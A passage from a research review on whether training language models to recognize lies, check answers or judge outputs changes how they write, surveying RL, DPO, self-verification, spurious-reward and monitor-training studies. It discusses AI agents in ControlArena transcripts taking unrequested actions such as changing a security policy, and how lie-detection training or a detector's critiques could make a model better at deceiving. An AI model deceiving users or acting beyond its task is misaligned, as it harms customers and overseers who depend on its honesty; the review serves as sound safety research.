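π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective, E[r] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ), makes the terms in π₀ cancel and leaves, for each prompt,

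β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Training can't change Z(x), which depends only on the starting model and the reward. It can at best reduce the remaining divergence to zero, which happens when π equals π*.

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(r/β) in place of p(property | text). Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the starting model as a prior and the reward as evidence, and treat filtering as another way to sample from the same kind of distribution. Their example is a filter that keeps a chatbot from cursing. The filter multiplies the probability of each text by b, which should be 1 for clean text and 0 for text with a curse, though their paper prints the two values swapped.

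For the retailer, suppose a reply earns a reward of 1 if the recognizer doesn't flag it and 0 if it does. The table shows the share of lies under the best policy for different values of β, and the result if flagged replies earn the reward instead.

| β | Lies, rewarding unflagged replies | Share of those lies that the recognizer misses | Lies, rewarding flagged replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 10% | 10% |
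| 1 | 4.9% | 23% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 45% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 94% | 49% |
| Close to 0 | 1.2% | 100% | 50% |

As β shrinks, the policy approaches the result of the filter. Lies become rarer, but the recognizer misses a larger share of those that remain. Here an undetected lie gets the same reward as an honest unflagged reply, so training raises the probability of both by the same factor. If undetected lies got more reward, as in Cundy and Gleave's setup, the best policy would raise their probability by a larger factor.

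Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write text with positive sentiment when a bug flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also changed the KL term in a way that kept the language natural. Human labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model, now rewarded for low-rated text, soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The reward model had learned to recognize bad text so that a policy could avoid it, and this made it equally useful for training a policy to produce such text.

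The formula describes a target that real training may not reach. RL can't directly reinforce a high-reward reply that the policy never samples. But unlike filtering a fixed model, each RL update changes what the policy samples next, so a series of small improvements may lead to replies that were very rare at the start.

A higher score from a reward model doesn't always mean better output. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that, at a given KL distance from the starting model, an explicit KL penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true quality of the output.

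In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) expected RL results to improve roughly in proportion to the reward model's ability, because recognizing good behavior should be closely related to achieving it. The formula partly supports this, since a more accurate reward gives the policy a better target. But a policy that rarely samples good behavior may still fail to reach that target.

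### Policies that are also reward models

The equation for the reward in the derivation above has another use. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov and colleagues, turns it into a training method that needs no separate reward model. The term β log Z(x) is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare a preferred reply y⁺ with a rejected reply y⁻:

r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) = β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) )

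Substituting this difference into the usual reward-model loss, −log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ), gives a loss that depends only on the probabilities of the two replies, so minimizing it trains the policy directly. Any policy therefore also defines an implicit reward model, which scores a reply by how much more probable it is under the policy than under the starting model.

Learning to judge replies may barely change what the model writes, even though the same probabilities determine both here. The score measures a change in probability, and a reply can become thousands of times more probable and still be unlikely. With β = 0.1, a score difference of 1 requires the ratio between the two replies' probabilities to change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the correct reply began with a probability of one in a trillion and became 22,000 times more probable, the model would still write it only about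 once in 45 million attempts.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ, while the total probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). They also demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on pairs of one valid and one invalid route. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but the model couldn't write a single valid route, even for networks from its training data.

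So a model can judge almost perfectly and still be unable to generate, even when the training acts directly on the probabilities it uses for writing. Most recognition training doesn't act directly on those probabilities, so we can't use the identity to predict how they will change.

### Shared weights

In the usual form of RL from human feedback, the recognizer (the reward model) and the writer (the policy) are separate networks. Ziegler and colleagues started both from the same language model, and tried several times to combine them into one network with two output layers. With at most 60,000 labeled examples for the reward model and 2 million training episodes for the policy, they couldn't keep the combined network good at both tasks without overfitting to the labels.

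The retailer's case is different, because the model first learns to label lies and then goes back to writing with the altered weights. A standard approximation shows what one small training step does to any other quantity f that the network computes. Razin and colleagues apply it to reward scores, but f could also be the log probability of a particular lie:

change in f ≈ −η · ⟨ ∇f, ∇L ⟩

L is the loss on the verdict, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and ∇f does the same for f. The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

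In a network with only two weights, if ∇L is (−2, 1), the step raises the first weight by 2η and lowers the second by η. The log probability of a lie then rises by η if its ∇f is (1, 1) and falls by η if its ∇f is (1, 3). The verdict loss doesn't determine whether the lie becomes more or less likely.

Learning to label lies could plausibly help a model avoid them or tell them better. The training might strengthen a feature inside the network that represents a conflict between a reply and the order record. When the model writes, later layers might use this feature to avoid false claims. If the model is instructed to deceive, they might instead use it to find a false claim that conflicts with as little of the record as possible. That would make the model better at deceiving, but might not make it more likely to deceive. It is also possible that the layers that choose the next word would not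 use the feature.

Razin and colleagues found that even training a model's writing probabilities directly can shift them the wrong way for related text. They gave small language models statements to agree or disagree with, and trained them to prefer four ways of agreeing over four ways of disagreeing. Models with a separate scoring layer then ranked paraphrases of these replies perfectly. Models scored by the implicit reward ranked the original replies perfectly but ranked the paraphrases correctly only about 2% of the time. Compared with where these models started, training had shifted their writing toward agreement in the trained wording but toward disagreement in the paraphrases.

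Part of the explanation is that raising the probability of one way to agree can lower the probability of another that would fit equally well in the same place in a sentence. A scoring layer doesn't have this problem, because it uses the network's internal state, which is similar for replies with similar meanings. The experiment used very few replies, so such a complete reversal may be unusual. On ordinary chat data, the implicit version was also less robust to paraphrase and translation, but it did as well or better when the subject changed to math or code.

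Training on the same data can also shift judging and writing by different amounts. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), fine-tuning a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain inverted its preferences in seven others. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model it was built from. Recognition training on a narrow topic can therefore change a network's judgments very broadly, but we can't infer from that change how much, if at all, its writing has changed. Measuring that requires experiments on the writing itself, which a later section describes.

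### Reasoning habits

A model that writes a critique before each verdict also practices a way of reasoning. In the refund example, training makes the model more likely to write a sentence such as "The record lists the refund as pending" when it has an order record and a claim to compare. When a customer later asks about a refund, the model again has a record, and it may make the same comparison if it reasons before replying.

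The probability of a reply then depends on the reasoning c that comes before it:

P(reply | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(reply | x, c)

Practice at judging could change how often the model writes each kind of reasoning, P(c | x), without changing how it replies after a given kind of reasoning. Suppose the model gives a false reply 2% of the time after checking the record and 12% of the time otherwise. If it checks in 20% of conversations, 10% of its replies are false. If training raises the share of conversations in which it checks to 80%, 4% are false.

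This kind of checking would correct honest mistakes more reliably than lies. Rereading the record helps a model that misread it, but may not help one that has the right information and states something else. Checking could even make deliberate lies harder to detect. A model that has written thousands of critiques has practiced listing the details that expose a lie, and if someone asks it to deceive, it could remove those details from its draft.

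The habit might also fail to carry over, either because the model learned to consult the record only after a question like "Did you lie?" or because it has to answer customers immediately, with no room for reasoning. This suggests a way to separate reasoning habits from other effects of shared weights. Training on a single verdict token gives no practice at written reasoning, so any resulting change in the model's replies must have another cause. If replies improve only after training with critiques, and the improvement disappears when the model has to answer at once, the written reasoning is probably responsible. Chen and colleagues' self-verification training could work through reasoning habits or through other effects of shared weights.

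## Learning to check answers and learning to solve problems

Math is convenient for testing whether practice at judging solutions makes a model better at writing them, because a program can check both the solutions and the verdicts against a known answer. Several groups have trained models to judge solutions and then measured how well those same models solve new problems. The goal in these experiments is always a correct answer, so they measure capability, not propensity or concealment.

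### Rewarding only the verdict

Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, at each of three sizes (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters). One copy earned rewards for solving math problems and the other only for judging its own answers. In the judging run, the model first answered a batch of questions several times each, and a program labeled the answers right or wrong. The researchers discarded malformed answers and questions the model never got right, then had the model judge equal numbers of the remaining right and wrong answers, spread over many questions. Both runs lasted 1,000 steps with the same batch size.

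On six math benchmarks, the copies trained to judge solved about as many problems as the copies trained to solve, and wrote shorter answers:

| Model size | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training to judge | Tokens per answer after training to solve | Tokens per answer after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
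| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The averages combine tests with different results. At 7B, the judging copy was 3.8 points ahead on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, but 6.4 points behind on AIME 2025, a hard exam with only 30 problems.

It is harder to say how much either kind of training helped, because this comparison leaves out the untrained models. Chen and colleagues give untrained solving scores only for the 1.5B model, on four of the benchmarks, using a majority vote over many sampled answers. The untrained model averaged 23.1%, the copy trained to solve 23.4%, and the copy trained to judge 25.1%. Training to solve had therefore achieved almost nothing by this measure, so matching it was a low bar. (A majority vote can hide progress, since a model that becomes more consistent may give the same winning answer as before.)

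Practice at solving probably lengthened the 7B model's answers, and it looks doubtful that practice at judging shortened them. *VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 78.6% on MATH500, with 635 tokens per answer. In the self-verification study, the copy trained to judge got 74.7% with 783 tokens, and the copy trained to solve got 70.9% with 2,437. Both trained copies scored lower than the untrained model, but the two groups may have used different prompts or marking rules, so we can't conclude that training made the model worse.

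If training a model to judge answers does improve its solving, this may be because it judges by solving. Suppose the model works out each problem itself and accepts the supplied answer only if it matches its own. In the half of the examples where the supplied answer is right, the model's verdict is right only if its own answer is too. GRPO compares several attempts at the same example, so it makes correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely, just as training to solve would. When the supplied answer is wrong, the model learns little, because nearly every attempt rejects it, including attempts that made a different mistake.

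A model that learns to spot false refund claims by looking up the refund gets practice at finding the truth, but not the same practice at inventing a falsehood that a customer would believe. So we can't assume that learning to detect lies would make a model better at lying just because learning to check answers can make it better at solving math problems.

One experiment suggests that the model also learned something about noticing errors. Chen and colleagues collected the untrained 7B model's reasoning on 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps to include mistakes, and asked each version of the model to continue. Compared with the untrained model, the copy trained to judge recovered and reached the right answer more often, while the copy trained to solve did only slightly better. A model could also recover by starting the problem again, but if that fully explained the result,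 training to solve should have helped more.

### Judging answers about images

A similar experiment with images had better controls. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text, on about 40,000 preference pairs. Each example had an image, a question and two answers from different models. A human or a GPT model had labeled one answer as better or both as equally good. The dataset included GPT's reasons for the labels, but the researchers removed them so that the model would have to come up with its own. Ninety percent of the reward depended on the verdict, and the rest on putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

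The model's average score over 24 tests rose from 54.3 to 57.4. Two of these tests measure judging and the other 22 measure answering, so the averages below separate the two groups. They come from the paper's scores on individual tests.

| Version of the model | Answering | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 53.4 | 61.3 |
| Untrained, told to reason first | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| Trained with only the format reward | 54.0 | 62.6 |
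| Trained to judge | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| Trained to answer | 56.7 | 57.2 |

The middle rows test whether the model improved just because it learned to reason before answering. Telling the untrained model to reason first, and then rewarding it only for following the format, produced 0.6 of the 3.0-point gain in answering. The share was larger on image reasoning, at 1.8 of 3.7 points. On tests of perception and general questions about pictures, the same two steps lowered the average from 58.6 to 57.4, whereas training to judge raised it to 60.7. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers about a picture teaches the model to look more closely and to notice claims that the picture doesn't support. If so, the benefit of learning to judge carries over to answering, and the retailer might hope for something similar from a model that learns to compare replies with the order record.

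The researchers repeated the training on two versions of MiMo-VL, a model from Xiaomi, and on Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Each model improved at answering by about one point. They reported the format control only for Qwen, so we don't know how much of these smaller gains came from learning to reason first.

### Whether solving teaches checking

Chen and colleagues argue that the transfer runs in one direction, with judging improving solving but not the reverse. Their own results support this only for the smaller models. They had each model judge solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

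| Model size | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

For the 7B model, training to solve problems raised judging accuracy by 4.4 points, and training to judge raised it by 5.0. This small difference is weak evidence for a basic asymmetry. The large gap at 1.5B is also hard to interpret, because the untrained model did worse than a coin flip. Some of its 16.7-point gain may have come from learning to give sensible verdicts at all.

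A larger model might learn more about checking from practice at solving because it can solve more of the problems it has to check. This would help less when the verdict depends on something other than whether the answer is correct. Preference labels for answers about images partly reflect what the annotators liked, and practice at solving seems to have made models worse at judging those answers. Wang, Li and colleagues tested four versions of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B that developers had trained further to answer questions about images. The original model scored 62.0 at judging when told to reason first, and the four trained models scored 59.8, 57.2, 53.9 and 32.3. The lowest-scoring model may often have failed to give a usable verdict, but the other three also scored below the original.

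Both groups also tried combining the two kinds of training and found that separate phases worked better than mixing. Chen and colleagues alternated between solving and judging, and got average solving accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% at the three sizes. Optimizing both at every step, as in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025), gave 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%. At 3B, though, alternating did no better than training on judging alone. In the image experiments, training the model to answer first and judge afterwards worked best, with an answering average of 57.5, compared with 55.5 for mixing.

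### Imitating another model's critiques

With RL, the model learns its own way of reaching a verdict. A developer can instead use SFT to train the model on finished critiques, as Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) did in *Critique Fine-Tuning*. They started with 50,000 questions and answers from educational and quiz websites; by their account, more than half contained errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer, and the researchers trained three models to reproduce the critiques. They then asked the models to solve math problems with no critique step.

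The researchers also trained copies to imitate answers instead. Imitating the original website answers made all three models worse. The table compares the more useful alternatives, with average accuracy over six math benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | Imitating answers GPT-4o approved | Imitating GPT-4o's own answers | Writing GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 21.8% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
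| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 36.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

The comparison with GPT-4o's own answers matters most, because the same teacher wrote the training text in both cases. Models trained on critiques scored 3.5 to 11.8 points higher. The critiques' greater length doesn't explain this, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached 55.2% when trained only on critiques about as long as ordinary answers. The critiques also didn't have to be very accurate. In a sample of 50, about a fifth contained mistakes, and training on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini still brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 52.0%.

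But a good critique often contains part of a solution. One of GPT-4o's example critiques corrects a student who thinks that mitosis produces eggs and sperm, and explains that meiosis does. A model trained to write this critique learns some biology as well as practicing judging answers. Wang, Yue and Chen didn't test critiques without such corrections, or critiques attached to the wrong answers, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of practicing judgment from the effect of learning the subject.

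The trained models' improvement doesn't seem to come from learning to check their own work. When the Qwen2.5-Math model critiqued its solutions and tried again if it found an error, its accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell. At the lowest sampling temperature tested, accuracy dropped from 78.8% without critiques to 77.2% with a critique in the same response, and to 77.9% with a separate critique and up to eight attempts. Training on critiques had helped the model's first attempts more than its second ones, and when checking its work it missed some real errors and rejected some correct solutions.

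Imitating critiques also doesn't always help. Wang, Li and colleagues tried SFT on the GPT explanations left out of their main experiment. The average over all 24 tests stayed between 53.6 and 54.4, about where it had started. Image reasoning improved by 0.8 to 2.0 points, but perception got worse. These explanations rated answers against five fixed criteria, which may teach less than a worked correction of a math mistake. The starting models also differed. Qwen-2.5-VL could already follow instructions well, but the math models hadn't been trained to do so, so they had more to gain from examples of careful explanation.

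### Shorter reasoning from a fixed verdict

A model may benefit from learning to judge solutions even if it doesn't write critiques. In the main experiments of *VeriThinker*, Chen, Ma and colleagues used SFT to train three models that reason at length before answering, two built on Qwen and one on Llama, on about 340,000 math solutions. The target output was always one of two fixed sentences, stating either that every step was correct or that there might be a mistake, so the models got no practice at explaining errors.

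After this training, the models used 24 to 34% fewer tokens on math problems. Chen and colleagues say the method sometimes reduces accuracy slightly, but average accuracy rose for all three models, by 0.4 to 3.1 points. Accuracy fell in three of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by at most 0.7 points.

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and recheck work that was already correct. A model that judges its own progress better could skip these needless checks. To test this, Chen, Ma and colleagues took partial solutions to 50 problems and measured the probability that each model would write "Wait" next. The model that had learned to judge was much less likely than the original model to write "Wait" after correct steps. It was about 1% more likely to do so when the researchers inserted an error, such as changing 3 × 7 = 21 to 3 × 7 = 27. A model trained to imitate short solutions became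 less likely to write "Wait" after both correct and incorrect steps.

They also changed the labels for one of the Qwen-based models. When they assigned the two sentences at random, the model's reasoning didn't get shorter. This is good evidence that the model had to learn something about the solutions, and that seeing many solutions followed by brief responses was not enough. Replacing the sentences with "North" and "South" worked about as well as the original labels. Swapping the original sentences, so that the model learned to call correct solutions mistaken and mistaken ones correct, also worked about as well.

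The results with swapped labels suggest that the ability to tell the two kinds of solution apart carried over, rather than any attitude expressed in the verdict. If lie detection works the same way, learning to separate lies from honest replies would not by itself make a model more honest.

Chen, Ma and colleagues found smaller benefits in models that don't reason at such length. Three Qwen models improved by 1.6 to 3.2 points on MATH500 and by 0.5 to 1.1 points on easier school problems, and their answers stayed about the same length. The training involved no written critiques, so these gains must come from other effects on the shared weights.

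### Models that improve under random rewards

Some models get better at math after RL training even when the rewards don't favor correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH500. Its accuracy rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers, 24.1 when they rewarded answers that matched an incorrect label, 21.4 when they assigned rewards at random, and 13.8 when they rewarded only the right format.

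Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, but training on them may bring out an ability the model already had, which researchers call elicitation. If training a model to judge answers does the same, the model could solve more problems afterwards without having learned anything from the verdicts.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's limit on how far an update can push a token's probability. The limits are typically 0.8 and 1.2 times the old value. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, because probabilities can't exceed 1, but it can reach its lower limit of 0.72, where the algorithm stops pushing it down. Random rewards push equally in both directions on average, so cutting off some downward pushes leaves a net upward push on tokens that the model already favored.

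Qwen2.5-Math already wrote code as part of its reasoning, a useful habit that this process could strengthen. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects newsletter post by one of the study's authors, reports that the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90% under meaningless rewards. Models without such a habit had less to gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the later debate, recounts that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

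Other researchers think Qwen was trained on the test problems. When given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested the Qwen model on newly generated calculations. On these, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave marginal and unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards caused performance to collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that meaningless rewards lead Qwen to recall memorized answers instead of reasoning.

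Memorization may not be the full explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave random rewards to an OLMo-2 model while it responded to strings of random tokens. The results depended sharply on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a math problem. The paper proposes that a prompt can bring out useful behavior even when it contains no real problem, and that random updates sometimes reinforce that behavior. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that formatting changes can substantially shift the scores of Qwen's math models before training, so training may partly make up for a poor prompt. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as still open, because the studies differ in their prompts, models and limits on updates.

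The studies of judging protect against this problem to different degrees:

| Study | Model families | Shuffled or random labels | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen | No | Training to solve |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Qwen, MiMo, Llama | No | Prompt alone, format reward alone, training to answer |
| Wang, Yue and Chen | Qwen, DeepSeek-Math | No | Imitating GPT-4o's answers, shorter critiques |
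| Chen, Ma and colleagues | Models built on Qwen and Llama | Yes, on one Qwen-based model | Swapped and neutral labels |

The elicitation explanation could most easily account for Chen and colleagues' result, since they used RL only on Qwen models and tested mostly on benchmarks older than AIME 2025. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which appeared after the Qwen2.5 models. The 7B copy trained to judge also fell furthest behind the copy trained to solve on that exam. This fits the elicitation explanation, but the evidence is weak because the exam has only 30 problems, and the judging copy was also behind on an older competition set. A better test would be to train a third copy with random rewards for its verdicts. If it solved as many problems as the copy rewarded for correct verdicts, learning to judge would not be the cause of the improvement in solving.

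The format control in the image study partly substitutes for that experiment. It used the same examples and algorithm, but its reward didn't depend on which answer was better, and it produced little improvement. However, once every attempt follows the format, they all get the same reward and GRPO has nothing left to reinforce. Random rewards are a harder test because they keep changing the model throughout training.

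GRPO's limits on updates can't explain the results of the two SFT studies, because SFT doesn't use them. SFT can still elicit an existing ability, but the gain for DeepSeek-Math shows that critiques can help outside the Qwen family. The random-label control in *VeriThinker* shows that at least one effect, on the length of a model's reasoning, requires labels that consistently separate right solutions from wrong ones. We can't infer from that control how much of the improvement in solving problems, in any of these studies, came from learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

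### Critics that help another model revise

A critic can be useful even if it is worse at solving problems than the model it criticizes. In Jin, Li and colleagues' *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker model criticizes the answer, and the strong model revises it. Qwen3-8B solved 71.7% of 60 AIME problems in one attempt, and 75.0% after revising with criticism from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40.0% alone. With a pair of Microsoft's Phi-4 models, revision raised accuracy at following detailed instructions from 61.6% to 72.1%, but raised accuracy on hard science questions only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

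Some of this improvement may come from having a second try. The researchers also selected and reused bad critiques, which had led the strong model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. On the instruction-following test, the model met the instructions in at least one of 16 attempts 77.8% of the time without critiques, 88.0% with the bad critiques, and 90.8% with critiques from the ordinary procedure. On science questions, the bad critiques gave no benefit by the same measure (83.3%, compared with 83.8% without critiques), while the ordinary ones raised the score to 90.4%. The content of the critique therefore seems to matter more for the science questions.

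Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to behave as though it had received the advice. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. For each critique they kept, they adjusted the model's token probabilities without the critique to match its probabilities with the critique. Its average accuracy on instructions reached 68.7%, and on science questions it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% before falling back to 39.3%. The training on science questions used a smaller Qwen model, so its starting score is lower than the one above. These gains were in the model that received the advice. Jin and colleagues did not train the critic on its own critiques or test whether giving advice made the critic a better solver.

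The same arrangement could improve deception. Suppose the retailer's trained lie detector can explain what gives a false reply away, and someone passes that explanation to a second model and tells it to rewrite the reply. The second model might then write a more convincing lie, even if training had not changed the detector's own ability to lie. A full test of capability would therefore have to measure both the lies the detector writes and the lies another model can write with its help.

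## What training on labels and scores does to a model's writing

Training a model to output a single verdict token gives it no practice at writing sentences, so any change in its writing must come from the weights that judging and writing share. Such training has improved models' writing in some studies and badly damaged it in others.

### One-token training that improves written reasoning

Martin and Roger trained Qwen3-8B to answer "1" or "0" when asked whether a user was seeking help with a cyberattack or similar harm. They then let the model reason in writing before it rated a transcript from 0 to 100, which it had not practiced in this training. Its AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.94.

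To find the source of such gains, the researchers looked at the model's reasoning about ControlArena transcripts. In these, an AI agent does a coding task and sometimes also does something nobody asked for, such as changing a security policy. The model reasoned about each transcript eight times. Before training, it mentioned the unrequested action in only some attempts. After training, it mentioned the action in nearly all of them, and gave a higher suspicion score when it did. Its scores for innocent transcripts also rose slightly but stayed well below the threshold of 50.

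RL on the written reasoning, with a reward for a score on the right side of 50, did about as well as one-token training, though Martin and Roger did not tune the RL much. The best model had one-token training first and RL afterwards. In another experiment, the model labeled the transcripts itself using written reasoning, had one-token training on those labels, and repeated the process. After five rounds, it approached the performance of a model trained on the true labels.

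One-token training also changed the model's summaries. Martin and Roger asked for summaries of transcripts that contained an unrequested action, and another model checked whether each summary mentioned the action and whether it described the action as routine or suspicious. Training on agent transcripts increased both the share of summaries that mentioned the action and the share that described it as suspicious. Training on cyber harm, a related subject, increased only the share that described the action as suspicious.

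The model kept its general abilities after training on 42,000 cyber-harm examples. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether replies obey instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit, went from 0.854 to 0.856. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, went from 0.595 to 0.596. Neither test measures how honest the model is or what it is willing to do.

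Martin and Roger found that Qwen3 writes better about harmful conduct in a transcript after training, but they did not test whether it became more likely to engage in the conduct it had learned to flag. Their data would have suited such a test. They generated the harmful conversations with a model that doesn't refuse, so the replies give detailed help. The loss excludes those replies, but Qwen3 reads thousands of them during training. The researchers could have sent Qwen3 similar requests before and after training, then counted how often it helped and judged how useful the help was. They could also have given it the agent tasks and counted unrequested actions.

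### When the trained question takes over

The training also had two side effects. In the first, which Martin and Roger call "overflowing", the model applies its trained question too broadly. After learning to flag cyberattacks, it also flagged chemical harm and misinformation, although the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. In the second, "sticking", the model ignores a new question about familiar material. When they showed it the same kinds of conversations and asked whether the user was French, it kept answering yes for the harmful ones, though it had answered this question correctly before training.

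The training data explains both. Every example paired the same kind of conversation with the same question, so the model could reduce its loss without reading the question. If the retailer's model had this problem, a manager who asked whether a customer sounded angry might instead be told whether the reply was a lie.

Sticking could also damage writing, because a reply to a customer is another output the retailer wants from the same kind of conversation. In the extreme case, the model would answer the customer with "honest". Further training on ordinary instructions largely removed both problems and only slightly reduced accuracy on the trained question.

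A similar problem may explain a result that looks at first like damage to writing. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) generated matching conversations in nine national varieties of English, including Irish, Nigerian and Philippine English. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to name the dialect of a conversation, to do "response completion", or to do both. In response completion, the model reads a conversation and chooses the reply in the right dialect from a list, so it does no free writing despite the task's name.

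The table averages their results over four conversation lengths and three versions of the dataset:

| Training | Naming the dialect | Choosing the reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 36% |
| Naming, 15% of the data | 91% | 26% |
| Naming, all the data | 95% | 21% |
| Choosing, 15% of the data | 46% | 90% |
| Choosing, all the data | 41% | 95% |
| Both tasks, all the data | 96% | 96% |

After a model was trained to name dialects on 15% of the data, it became 10.6 points worse at choosing replies. Training it to choose replies instead made it about 14 points better at naming dialects. Oh et al. suggest that a model can name a dialect from a few telltale words but has to compare similar replies more closely to choose between them. This could explain why learning to name dialects didn't help the model choose replies, but it doesn't explain why the model got worse.

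The harm may have come from sticking, meaning that the model kept treating the new task as the old one, because both present a conversation and a set of options. The harm grew with more training on naming and disappeared when the model trained on both tasks, as we would expect if the model had started ignoring the instructions. Oh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also asked models to write freely in a given dialect, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. They considered the judge unreliable because language models know too little about dialects, and they left training for free writing to future work. The 10.6-point drop is therefore evidence that one kind of judging can interfere with another, but it is little evidence about writing.

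### A case where free writing suffered

*Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024), an older study, did measure free writing and found severe damage. Sun and Dredze fine-tuned all the weights of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on one task at a time, using 6,000 examples per task. Two were classification tasks, in which the model decided how one sentence relates logically to another or whether two sentences mean the same thing. The other two were writing summaries and questions.

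After training on a classification task, the model scored on average 61.4% lower on writing tasks than it did without fine-tuning. Training on writing changed its classification scores by only 0.3%. Llama3-8B's writing scores fell 61.0% after classification training, so the drop wasn't limited to very small models.

How much ability these models lost is less certain. The writing score, ROUGE-L, measures how much of a reference text's wording appears in the output in the same order. A model that has learned to give a one-word label and stop would score close to zero, even if it could still write a good summary under other conditions. But Sun and Dredze put four worked examples of the task in the prompt, so if the models were giving labels out of habit, the examples weren't enough to break it.

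The evidence that training on writing doesn't harm classification is also weaker than it seems. Sun and Dredze point out that OLMo-1B was no better than guessing on the classification tasks to begin with, so it had little classification ability to lose.

### Labels that teach the wrong cue

Even when one-token training leaves a model's other abilities intact, the model may learn something other than what the labels were meant to teach. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained OLMo 2 7B to say whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Every version trained on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Four versions also trained on about 2,000 judgments of news articles, and only the judgments differed among these four.

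One version got correct labels and another got random ones. A third got labels based on the stereotype that AI writing is more formal. The more formal half of the human articles and the more formal half of the AI articles were labeled "AI", so only half the labels were correct. The fourth practiced judging the articles' topics instead of who wrote them.

The table shows how well each version's preference for answering "AI" separated AI texts from human ones. Laubrock reports a sensitivity index, d′, which converts to AUROC by the formula Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

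| Added judgments | New articles like those in training | Local newspaper | Textbook summaries | Short chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Correct authorship | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Formality stereotype | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Random authorship | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Topic | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Training on correct labels helped the model recognize AI-written articles even in the local newspaper, where a different AI had written them. On chat messages, it made the model worse than guessing. The features that mark a news article as AI-written apparently mark a chat message as human-written. Simple classifiers that used only word patterns from the news articles made the same mistake, so the reversal comes from the texts, not the model.

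The stereotype had smaller effects. It improved judgments of textbook summaries, where the AI texts really were more formal than the human ones. It seemed to worsen judgments of newspaper texts, where the AI texts were less formal, but that difference was not statistically reliable.

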